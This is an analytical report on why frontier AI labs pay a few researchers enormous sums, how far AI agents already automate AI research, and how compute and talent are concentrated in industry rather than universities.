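Employers act as though a few people are worth enormous sums. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left Google in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. He returned in 2024 in a deal that eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) values at $2.7 billion. He became a technical co-lead of Gemini, and according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026), many people credited him with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, he left for OpenAI.

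For $2.7 billion, Google got Shazeer, several other researchers and a licence to Character.AI's technology (Neowin, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, 2026). Google could have licensed a better chatbot for much less, so it was probably paying mainly for the people.

Meta made its best-known offers in the summer of 2025, when it was setting up its superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those people, and Meta's technology chief told employees that Altman had exaggerated how common such offers were. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down about half as much. His ability can't have doubled between the two offers, so bargaining must explain much of the final amount.

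When exceptional researchers leave, colleagues often follow. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. In the year before July 2026, the company also moved most of the original authors to other work. It evidently thought they were more useful elsewhere or no longer needed on AlphaFold.

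Investors make similar bets on founders. David Silver, who led the team behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to build a system that learns from its own experience. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). Investors therefore valued the company at $4 billion before the new money. The Deep Dive (2026) concluded that "all it has is David Silver", noting that it had no product, revenue or public roadmap.

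That was an exaggeration even then. According to Fortune (2026), British company records show that an entrepreneur, Geordie Rose, set up the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director only in January. By September it was hiring rapidly. The money matters too, because at $2 per H100-hour, $1.1 billion would rent about 63,000 H100s for a year. Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and a British government fund among the investors. Silver's reputation persuaded them to provide the compute and staff that his ideas require. Few equally good but unknown researchers could have persuaded them to do the same.

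Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, may be able to do the same. In August 2026 he left with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found a company called Discovery Loop.

### Why a replaceable person can earn a fortune

Labs have such large budgets that a slight advantage can justify paying someone these sums, even if others could do the job almost as well. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. Somebody who made this compute 1% more productive would be worth about $120 million a year to the company. The same improvement would be worth $10,000 to a university group that spends $1 million a year.

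Suppose that the next-best candidate would make the compute 0.8% more productive. The difference between the two is worth $24 million a year, so Anthropic could sensibly pay that much more for the better one, even though the other would provide four-fifths of the gain. The economist Sherwin Rosen made the general point in 1981 that small differences in talent lead to large differences in income when one person's work can serve a huge market.

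A researcher can also be worth more to an employer than to the field. If Shazeer helps OpenAI overtake Google, OpenAI may take customers from Google while AI as a whole progresses at about the same speed. Google would therefore have had reason to pay him a lot to stay, even if he did the same work at OpenAI as he would have done at Google.

Labs may be paying partly for what a recruit has learned at a rival. In the earlier example of a lab that tests 200 ideas, the small tests alone take as much chip time as four final training runs. A recruit who already knows that 100 of those ideas fail could save the equivalent of two final runs, worth several hundred million dollars or more. The recruit needn't have thought of any of the ideas or be better than their former colleagues. Confidentiality agreements forbid recruits to share secrets, but they are unlikely to forget which experiments failed.

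This explanation fits some cases better than others. Shazeer went to OpenAI directly from the leadership of Gemini, so he presumably knew a great deal about Google's methods. But before Google rehired him in 2024, he had spent three years at a start-up rather than a main competitor, so his knowledge of rivals can't have been the main attraction. Google seems to have valued his ability, his reputation, or both.

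If employers are mainly buying knowledge of rivals' methods, someone who left a leading lab last month should get a much better offer than an equally good researcher who left two years ago. Public information on pay isn't detailed enough to check this. Employers can also misjudge what a researcher is worth. When several compete for the same person, the one with the highest estimate usually makes the hire, and so tends to overpay.

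Very few people may once have had the relevant knowledge. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was happening at the frontier. His estimate was an insider's impression rather than a count, and he was thinking at least as much of people who saw where AI was heading as of those who could build it.

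Even if he was right in 2024, the number must be much larger now. Several thousand people probably work on training frontier models, and those who change employers take some of their experience with them. If high pay mostly reflects scarce experience, the premium should shrink as more people gain that experience, unless compute budgets grow even faster. If it reflects rare ability, training thousands more engineers won't reduce it much.

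## What changes when AI systems do research work

A lab that wants another researcher as good as Noam Shazeer has to find one and outbid its rivals. If an AI system could do his job, the lab could run another copy as soon as it had the chips. No system can do his job yet, but AI agents (language models that use tools and work through long tasks without step-by-step instructions) already write most of Anthropic's code and run many of its experiments.

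Agents could strengthen individuals, who would no longer need to hire a team to try out a big idea. They could also strengthen the companies with the most chips, because those companies can run the most agents.

### How many agents a lab can run

Tadepalli describes the supply of AI research labour as

X = ν × Z,

where Z is the inference compute a lab gives to research, ν is how much research labour each unit of that compute supplies, and X is the total, measured in human researchers. Suppose a lab sets aside 10,000 chips and each can run ten agents. It then has 100,000 agents. It can double that number by buying another 10,000 chips, or by finding a way to run each agent with half the compute.

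According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that was the average day and night, they worked as many hours as

30,000 × 168 ÷ 40 = 126,000

people with a 40-hour week. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so this is about 24 agent jobs for each of them.

OpenAI's figure is much lower. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. Anthropic may use agents more heavily, but a gap this large probably means the companies count different things; for example, one may include time that agents spend waiting for a program to finish.

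Neither number measures how many researchers the agents could replace, because an hour of agent time can produce a week's worth of code or nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about the 3.1 figure, which measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents.

### The labs' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the task without any human involvement.

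Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it was fully autonomous, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. These cover more kinds of work than a count of code would, but they may not show how often a supervisor had to step in to help the agent. Epoch AI calls its task list a first attempt, based on reading and brainstorming, and a different list could give a different percentage.

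Even a precise figure of 26% wouldn't say how much faster the research goes. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of research tasks, the most that L human researchers can achieve is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

even with unlimited compute to run agents. Here σ is his elasticity between research tasks, 0.61 in his own estimate. If σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and the researchers can only spread themselves over the tasks that remain.

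| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest possible gain if σ is 0 | Largest possible gain if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

The result depends heavily on which tasks count as ones AI can do. Anthropic belongs in the first row if we count only the work that Claude leads, and in the last row if we count everything at level 3 or above. The first row is closer to the truth, because people still do much of the work at level 3. Even the gain in that row is an upper limit, because somebody has to supervise the agents.

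OpenAI claims it now has an "automated research intern", which it had promised for September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of human help. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

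OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Agents with these success rates are useful to a researcher who can check their work, but the researcher could not leave them in charge of a project for a week.

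Measures of output are harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. People also have to review the code, which has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, but the company has also bought many more chips, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

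### What staff believe and what outsiders find

One way around these problems is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

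OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as the full team without agents, then agents help the team as much as adding two-thirds more staff would. Under the assumptions used earlier for human researchers (an elasticity of 1, a third of research effort coming from labour, and a λ of 0.5), this increase would speed up progress by only about 9%. The answer about compute implies a speedup of roughly 13%.

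METR's later findings suggest a much bigger effect. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the finding applies to easily measured tasks. An important part of the evidence was a plot of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three internal ones better than any the public had seen. The line became about twice as steep around October 2025.

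METR ruled out extra compute as the cause. A big discovery or a burst of hiring might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think either could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, without that AI the company would have been moving roughly 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

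A test of whether agents can do original research supports that last conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it. They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but the best agent achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. These are early results based on one paper, so agents might do better or worse on another problem.

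More favourable results tend to come from easier tests. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that chose a topic, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing shows that the paper looked like ordinary research but doesn't show that it advanced the field.

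Anthropic's most impressive example is an AI safety project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

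Agents are also worse at deciding what to do next than readers might conclude from one of Anthropic's headline figures. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models might therefore help a researcher who is stuck, but following their suggestions would often set back one who is doing well.

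### Whether the process can sustain itself

If better AI does more research and the research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating even without more chips or people. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion and argues that it requires agents to improve in two ways at once.

Suppose a lab has enough compute to run 1,000 agents that can do half of the tasks in AI research. Making the agents a thousand times more efficient but no more capable would let the lab run a million of them, but all of them would eventually have to wait for people to do the other half. If the lab instead made the agents capable of every task without making them more efficient, it would still have only 1,000 agents to do twice as much work.

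Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, meaning the number of times each doubles when the lab's cumulative research effort doubles. Progress sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. Otherwise, each round adds too little research effort to produce the next. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the 1.07 mentioned earlier for efficiency, which is barely enough. Progress sustained itself in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of all simulations.

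Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the return to research at about 1, which is also almost exactly on the dividing line. Better data on efficiency would help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model includes only the compute that runs the agents, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. If progress depends on large experiments as heavily as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, a million agents with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

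A process that does not sustain itself can still make a lab much faster. METR criticised Anthropic's February report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

### What one person can do with agents

Andrej Karpathy is the best example of an individual using agents for AI research. In March 2026 Karpathy, then an independent researcher, said he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). That month he released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent experiment on a language model overnight.

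The agent edits the training code and trains a small model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model's predictions improve, discards it if they don't, and then tries another. A single graphics card can run about 100 such tests in a night. Karpathy reported that after about two days, the agent had found around 20 changes that also helped a larger model. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

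Karpathy had already tuned that code himself, so an 11% improvement is a real achievement. The agent's work fits the first part of Carmack's plan, in which an individual tries many ideas cheaply. But the agent had a single number to improve and learned within five minutes whether a change had improved it. Frontier researchers often have neither a single target nor quick results, because they may not know which measurement predicts a useful model, and some of their ideas show their value only in runs that cost millions of dollars.

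In Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, one engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows at once. A port reproduces existing software, so the old version shows what the new one should do, and tests can catch many of the mistakes. This lets one person supervise far more work than anyone could read. AGI researchers have no existing AGI to compare a new one with. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so the port shows what an individual can do with the support of a frontier lab.

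Anthropic expects such gains to spread. It thinks a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one. If AI development becomes largely automated, it thinks the same company might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. Anthropic has a financial interest in this forecast because it sells the agents these companies would use.

Small groups that produce more with AI agents wouldn't necessarily account for a larger share of progress. If agents make everyone ten times as productive, a lab of 1,000 people still does 1,000 times as much as one person working alone. Individuals gain most on projects with a fixed size. For example, someone who could never have written a complete training system can now have one, and it is no less useful to them because a lab could build a hundred. The lab's greater output matters a lot in a race to build the next frontier model.

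### Why labs may gain more

The comparison above assumes that everybody gets the same number of agents, but in practice the number depends on how much they can spend. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a bill that the programmer Peter Steinberger ran up with 100 agents. Each cost about $13,000 a month, and even an optimised version would have cost about $3,000. At those prices, an outsider who wanted 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic runs on its main platform, would pay between $90 million and $390 million a month. Very few individuals could afford even a hundredth of that. Anthropic doesn't have to pay itself the list price, and its agents may also use less compute than Steinberger's.

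OpenAI's researchers use agents on a similar scale. The median researcher's daily use would have cost an outside customer more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Over 250 working days, the October rate comes to $600,000 a year. Epoch AI found in early October that this use had recently been doubling about every month. According to OpenAI's own figures, the median researcher's use grew more slowly, by 62% between September and October, while use at the 90th percentile rose by 105%, to $23,000 a day.

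These sums measure usage rather than output, so an agent that runs all night without making progress still raises a researcher's total. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly enough to include managers and people who build infrastructure. Still, few universities could afford to let half their researchers spend $2,400 a day.

Labs can also use their best models before anyone else. Anthropic's March poll was about Mythos Preview, which the company didn't announce until April. OpenAI's staff began using agents much more in late July, and the programmer Willison (2026) guesses that this was when they got early access to GPT-6 Astra, which customers couldn't use until September. METR saw three unreleased models at Anthropic that outsiders couldn't use at any price. If each model helps to build the next, a lead of even a month or two could be worth more than it was when models were only products.

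Finally, someone has to choose among the ideas that agents produce and find the chips to test them. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more projects than it can pursue. People still make these choices, as the UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer*. If agents do more of the remaining work, each decision directs more labour. A senior researcher at a lab could then have more influence, while a junior one whose main skill is running other people's experiments could have less.

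This influence depends on the employer's permission. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute used for Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of that compute to other models, and total compute use hardly changed. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents at a lab can lose access to the best ones in a day, but the lab keeps the chips and can use them for other work.

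## Who controls the computing power and employs the researchers

OpenAI can cut off its researchers' access to a model within a day, but like Anthropic, it rents nearly all its compute from cloud companies, some of which train rival models. The company that owns a chip and the lab that uses it have different kinds of control, so it helps to count them separately.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly four-fifths of Google's compute is in chips it designed itself.

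Owners outside the five still have far more compute than they used to. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, it grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The other owners' share fell from 37% to 29% over that period, so their compute must have grown about sixfold.

These are estimates, because chip makers rarely say who bought what. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from total sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the lab that rents them. Some data centres have several owners, and Epoch AI does not apply strict legal criteria to decide between them.

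A company that rents computing power can choose which experiments to run until its contract ends, but the owner decides who gets new capacity and at what price. When SpaceXAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, it gave up the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that it still owned. Google's position is more delicate because it both supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, which would make it less dependent on companies that rent out computing power, but it would still depend on Google as a manufacturer.

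### Who uses them

Epoch AI also estimated how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column below compares each median estimate with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
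| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded in May that the five together probably used less than half.

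The five labs' share is probably less than half, but this is not certain, partly because the total of 16 million depends on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running. If it takes two, only about 12 million were, and the five labs' share rises to 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add up to another 5% of the world total.

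The labs' share isn't higher mainly because Google and Meta use much of their compute for other things. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and recommendation systems like YouTube's. Meta needs many chips to choose what people see on Instagram. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and people working on images, biology or robotics use much of the remaining compute.

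The labs' share of the world's computing power will probably rise. According to forecasts that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier and, according to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4. If the two together have a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing at the same speed only if the whole industry grew as fast, because there would be little compute left to take over from others.

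### What an employee gets and what an academic gets

A rough comparison shows how far a university researcher is from this. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, leaving out what it used to serve customers, was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Tetley (2026) reported a staff of about 4,500 the following March. That gives

1,743,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 194

H100-equivalents for each employee. Using the ends of the interval for OpenAI's compute, the answer is between 139 and 243.

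*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides the best figures for academics, from an April 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. The chips ranged from gaming cards to Nvidia's A100, which is a little under a third as fast as an H100. Four A100s equal about 1.25 H100s, so the average OpenAI employee has about 155 times as much compute as an academic with four A100s. If the academic can use those chips only a quarter of the time, the ratio is about 620.

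These numbers come from different years, and academics may have better chips now. A fairer comparison uses OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, about 103,000 H100-equivalents, and its staff of about 770. If half the compute went to research then too, OpenAI had 67 H100-equivalents of research compute per employee, 53 times as much as an academic with four A100s. Epoch AI thinks more than half went to research in 2024, so the ratio may have been higher.

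The survey also has weaknesses. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups, and people who are short of chips may have been more eager to answer. About 60% were PhD students. Dividing OpenAI's chips by its entire staff, including salespeople who never run experiments, understates the compute available to each researcher. But employees can't each use the average of 194 chips as they like, because big shared projects take up many of them.

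Academics can sometimes get more computing power by borrowing it. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a lab at Northeastern University where each researcher who develops new methods has about one workstation GPU. They test ideas on it, then move to a handful of shared university machines with eight A100s each. For the largest experiments, they rely on outside nonprofit clusters with dozens of such machines. A whole cluster of 24 machines would equal about 60 H100s, less than a third of one OpenAI employee's share.

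### What public programmes add

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It brings together computing, data and models from public bodies and more than 25 companies. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that it has supported over 800 projects. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre that appears permanent, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, but the programme still has no permanent legal status. Earlier that year, a group of senators from both parties reintroduced a bill that would grant it that status.

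NSF, which describes access to AI infrastructure in the United States as "highly uneven", has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional "AI Infrastructure Hubs". At $2 an hour each, that would rent 5,700 H100s for a year, or 0.65% of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. If ten hubs split these equally and each served 500 researchers, there would be slightly more than one H100 per researcher. But NSF intends its money to pay for coordination, training and technical staff, while states, universities, companies and donors provide most of the hardware. The hubs could therefore end up with more chips than this, or with fewer if the partners contribute less than NSF hopes. They will also serve scientists in every field, most of whom don't work on AI methods.

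One respondent to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues mentioned a plan to provide 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. That would be an excellent resource by academic standards, but OpenAI has about that much computing power for every 52 employees.

Extra public compute may also go mostly to people who already have some. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. They may have had more projects that needed it. But researchers at small colleges may not know that the resources exist, or may have nobody nearby to help them apply.

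### Who gets to publish

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the first large study of how this divide affects research. It used 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences to examine what changed after 2012, when AlexNet's victory made graphics chips suddenly important.

They used conferences on other subjects, such as software engineering, to predict how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning, then compared the prediction with the actual number. Counting papers alone wouldn't have been enough, because the whole of computer science was growing.

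| Group | Difference from the prediction, papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The large firms averaged 23 papers a year at each computer-science conference, so 44 more is a large increase. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the pattern partly to unequal access to compute. They support this with an analysis of the words in the papers, which shows that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

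That explanation doesn't easily account for the gains of the top 50 universities. They gained almost as much as the firms, although Ahmed and Wahed say that elite universities also lacked compute and large datasets. These universities may have borrowed both from firms, which mostly chose elite universities as partners. Or skilled people may have mattered as much as chips, and the best universities had more of them. The study can't fully separate these two explanations. It does show that a simple contrast between industry and universities is misleading, because the top universities gained while middle- and lower-ranked ones lost ground.

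### Who trains large models

Researchers can often publish a paper using only a few chips, but they need many to train a large model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) took a database of about 650 notable models and examined the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams entirely from industry produced 81%.

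Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that were notable only for being widely used, because such models are likely to come from companies and could have biased this result. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that came out in 2022, they counted 16 from industry alone and one from universities alone.

Industry is even further ahead in the latest figures. Stanford HAI reports that of 95 notable models in 2025, 87 (91.6%) came from industry, one came from a university, and five were collaborations between the two. This count covers notable models of every size, so it isn't a direct continuation of the earlier series. It also depends on which models Epoch AI's staff choose to include in the database, though only a very different selection would put universities back near the lead.

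A lack of chips is one cause among several. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster needs specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that much academic work doesn't need large models. A professor may also have little interest in spending a year making small improvements to a chatbot. Companies have hired many of the people who might have led large-model projects at universities. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

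### Who can check the results

When companies train nearly all the large models, outsiders depend on them for the information needed to test their claims. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled papers from the NeurIPS conference and found 94 that introduced a new model. About 81% of purely academic teams had published their code. After adjusting for year and number of authors, the researchers estimated that teams entirely from industry were 32 percentage points less likely to do so, a rate of about 49%. With only 94 papers, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

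They also argue that academics are better placed to publish bad news, since a company that exposes the weaknesses of its own model may lose customers or reveal a secret. Companies have reason to look for faults, because a model that fails less often is worth more, but they have less reason to publish what they find.

Disclosure has worsened since that study. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It has since fallen to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford report.

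### What academics still contribute

Counts of large models leave out much of what universities do. The Stanford group that invented direct preference optimisation changed how Meta and others finish their models, but that work wouldn't put the group on a list of model developers. Stanford researchers also led the work on FlashAttention, a faster way to run a Transformer's central calculation, which developers across the industry adopted. Students at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Companies soon advertised their rankings on it, and its founders later turned it into a company.

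Much of this work needs little compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs, the same number available to the typical academic in the earlier survey. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, especially in industry. But better-equipped institutions may also have better-known researchers, so computing power may not be the cause.

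Academics can even train small models from scratch. Pythia-1B's developers trained the billion-parameter language model on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with better software settings and memory savings, four A100s could do the same job in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192. Two gaming cards, in a machine costing about $4,000 in total, would take 108 days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the four A100s 170 days, longer than most students can have them.

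Small controlled experiments like these can correct mistakes that large labs make. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. People at first credited its success to the way OpenAI scored the matches during training, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that this explained less of it than they had thought. If more groups had been able to run such tests, the field might have found out sooner.

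Academics also build on models that companies release. Google published BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying models of this type more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Researchers can therefore work with models they could never have paid for themselves, but companies partly choose what academics study and can stop releasing models at any time.

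Some open models come from neither companies nor universities. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters, and Stanford HAI's figure for xAI's Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. OLMo performs about as well on several tests, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. It may not match Grok 4 on other tests, and the institute has much more money than an ordinary university department. Still, OLMo is good evidence that a team without a giant cluster can find methods that big labs would want to copy.

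### Where researchers move

Hiring has become more concentrated along with compute. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI-related jobs between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most of these people took on 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

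Li and colleagues also measured how strongly past hiring helps a firm hire again. If a firm's chance of attracting the next recruit is proportional to H^α, where H is the number it has already attracted, an α above 1 means that big recruiters pull further ahead. They estimated α at 1.046 for AI jobs in the United States and 0.965 for other jobs, a modest difference. A firm with ten times as many past recruits as a rival would attract about 11 times as many new ones in AI and about nine times as many elsewhere.

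Two other results make the concentration look less alarming. In ordinary jobs, the top tenth of firms received an even larger share, about 83%, so AI hiring was becoming more like the rest of the labour market. The leading firms also changed more often in AI, where about 27% of American firms in the top tenth of the network dropped out of that group within a year, compared with less than 10% in the network for other jobs. The data end in 2022, before most of the current boom, and cover anyone with an AI-related job at companies as varied as Amazon and Walmart, so they are better evidence about AI staff in general than about people who train frontier models.

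Nolan reports that Zeki compared the number of research and engineering staff who joined each leading lab with the number who left. At Google DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to roughly 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, it was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

A high ratio can simply mean that a lab is growing fast. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, and one grows by 20% while the other grows by 150%, their ratios are 3 to 1 and 16 to 1. We can partly correct for this. If a lab starts the year with N people, grows by a fraction g and loses a fraction q, it has to hire (g + q) × N people, so the ratio is

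(g + q) ÷ q = 1 + g ÷ q.

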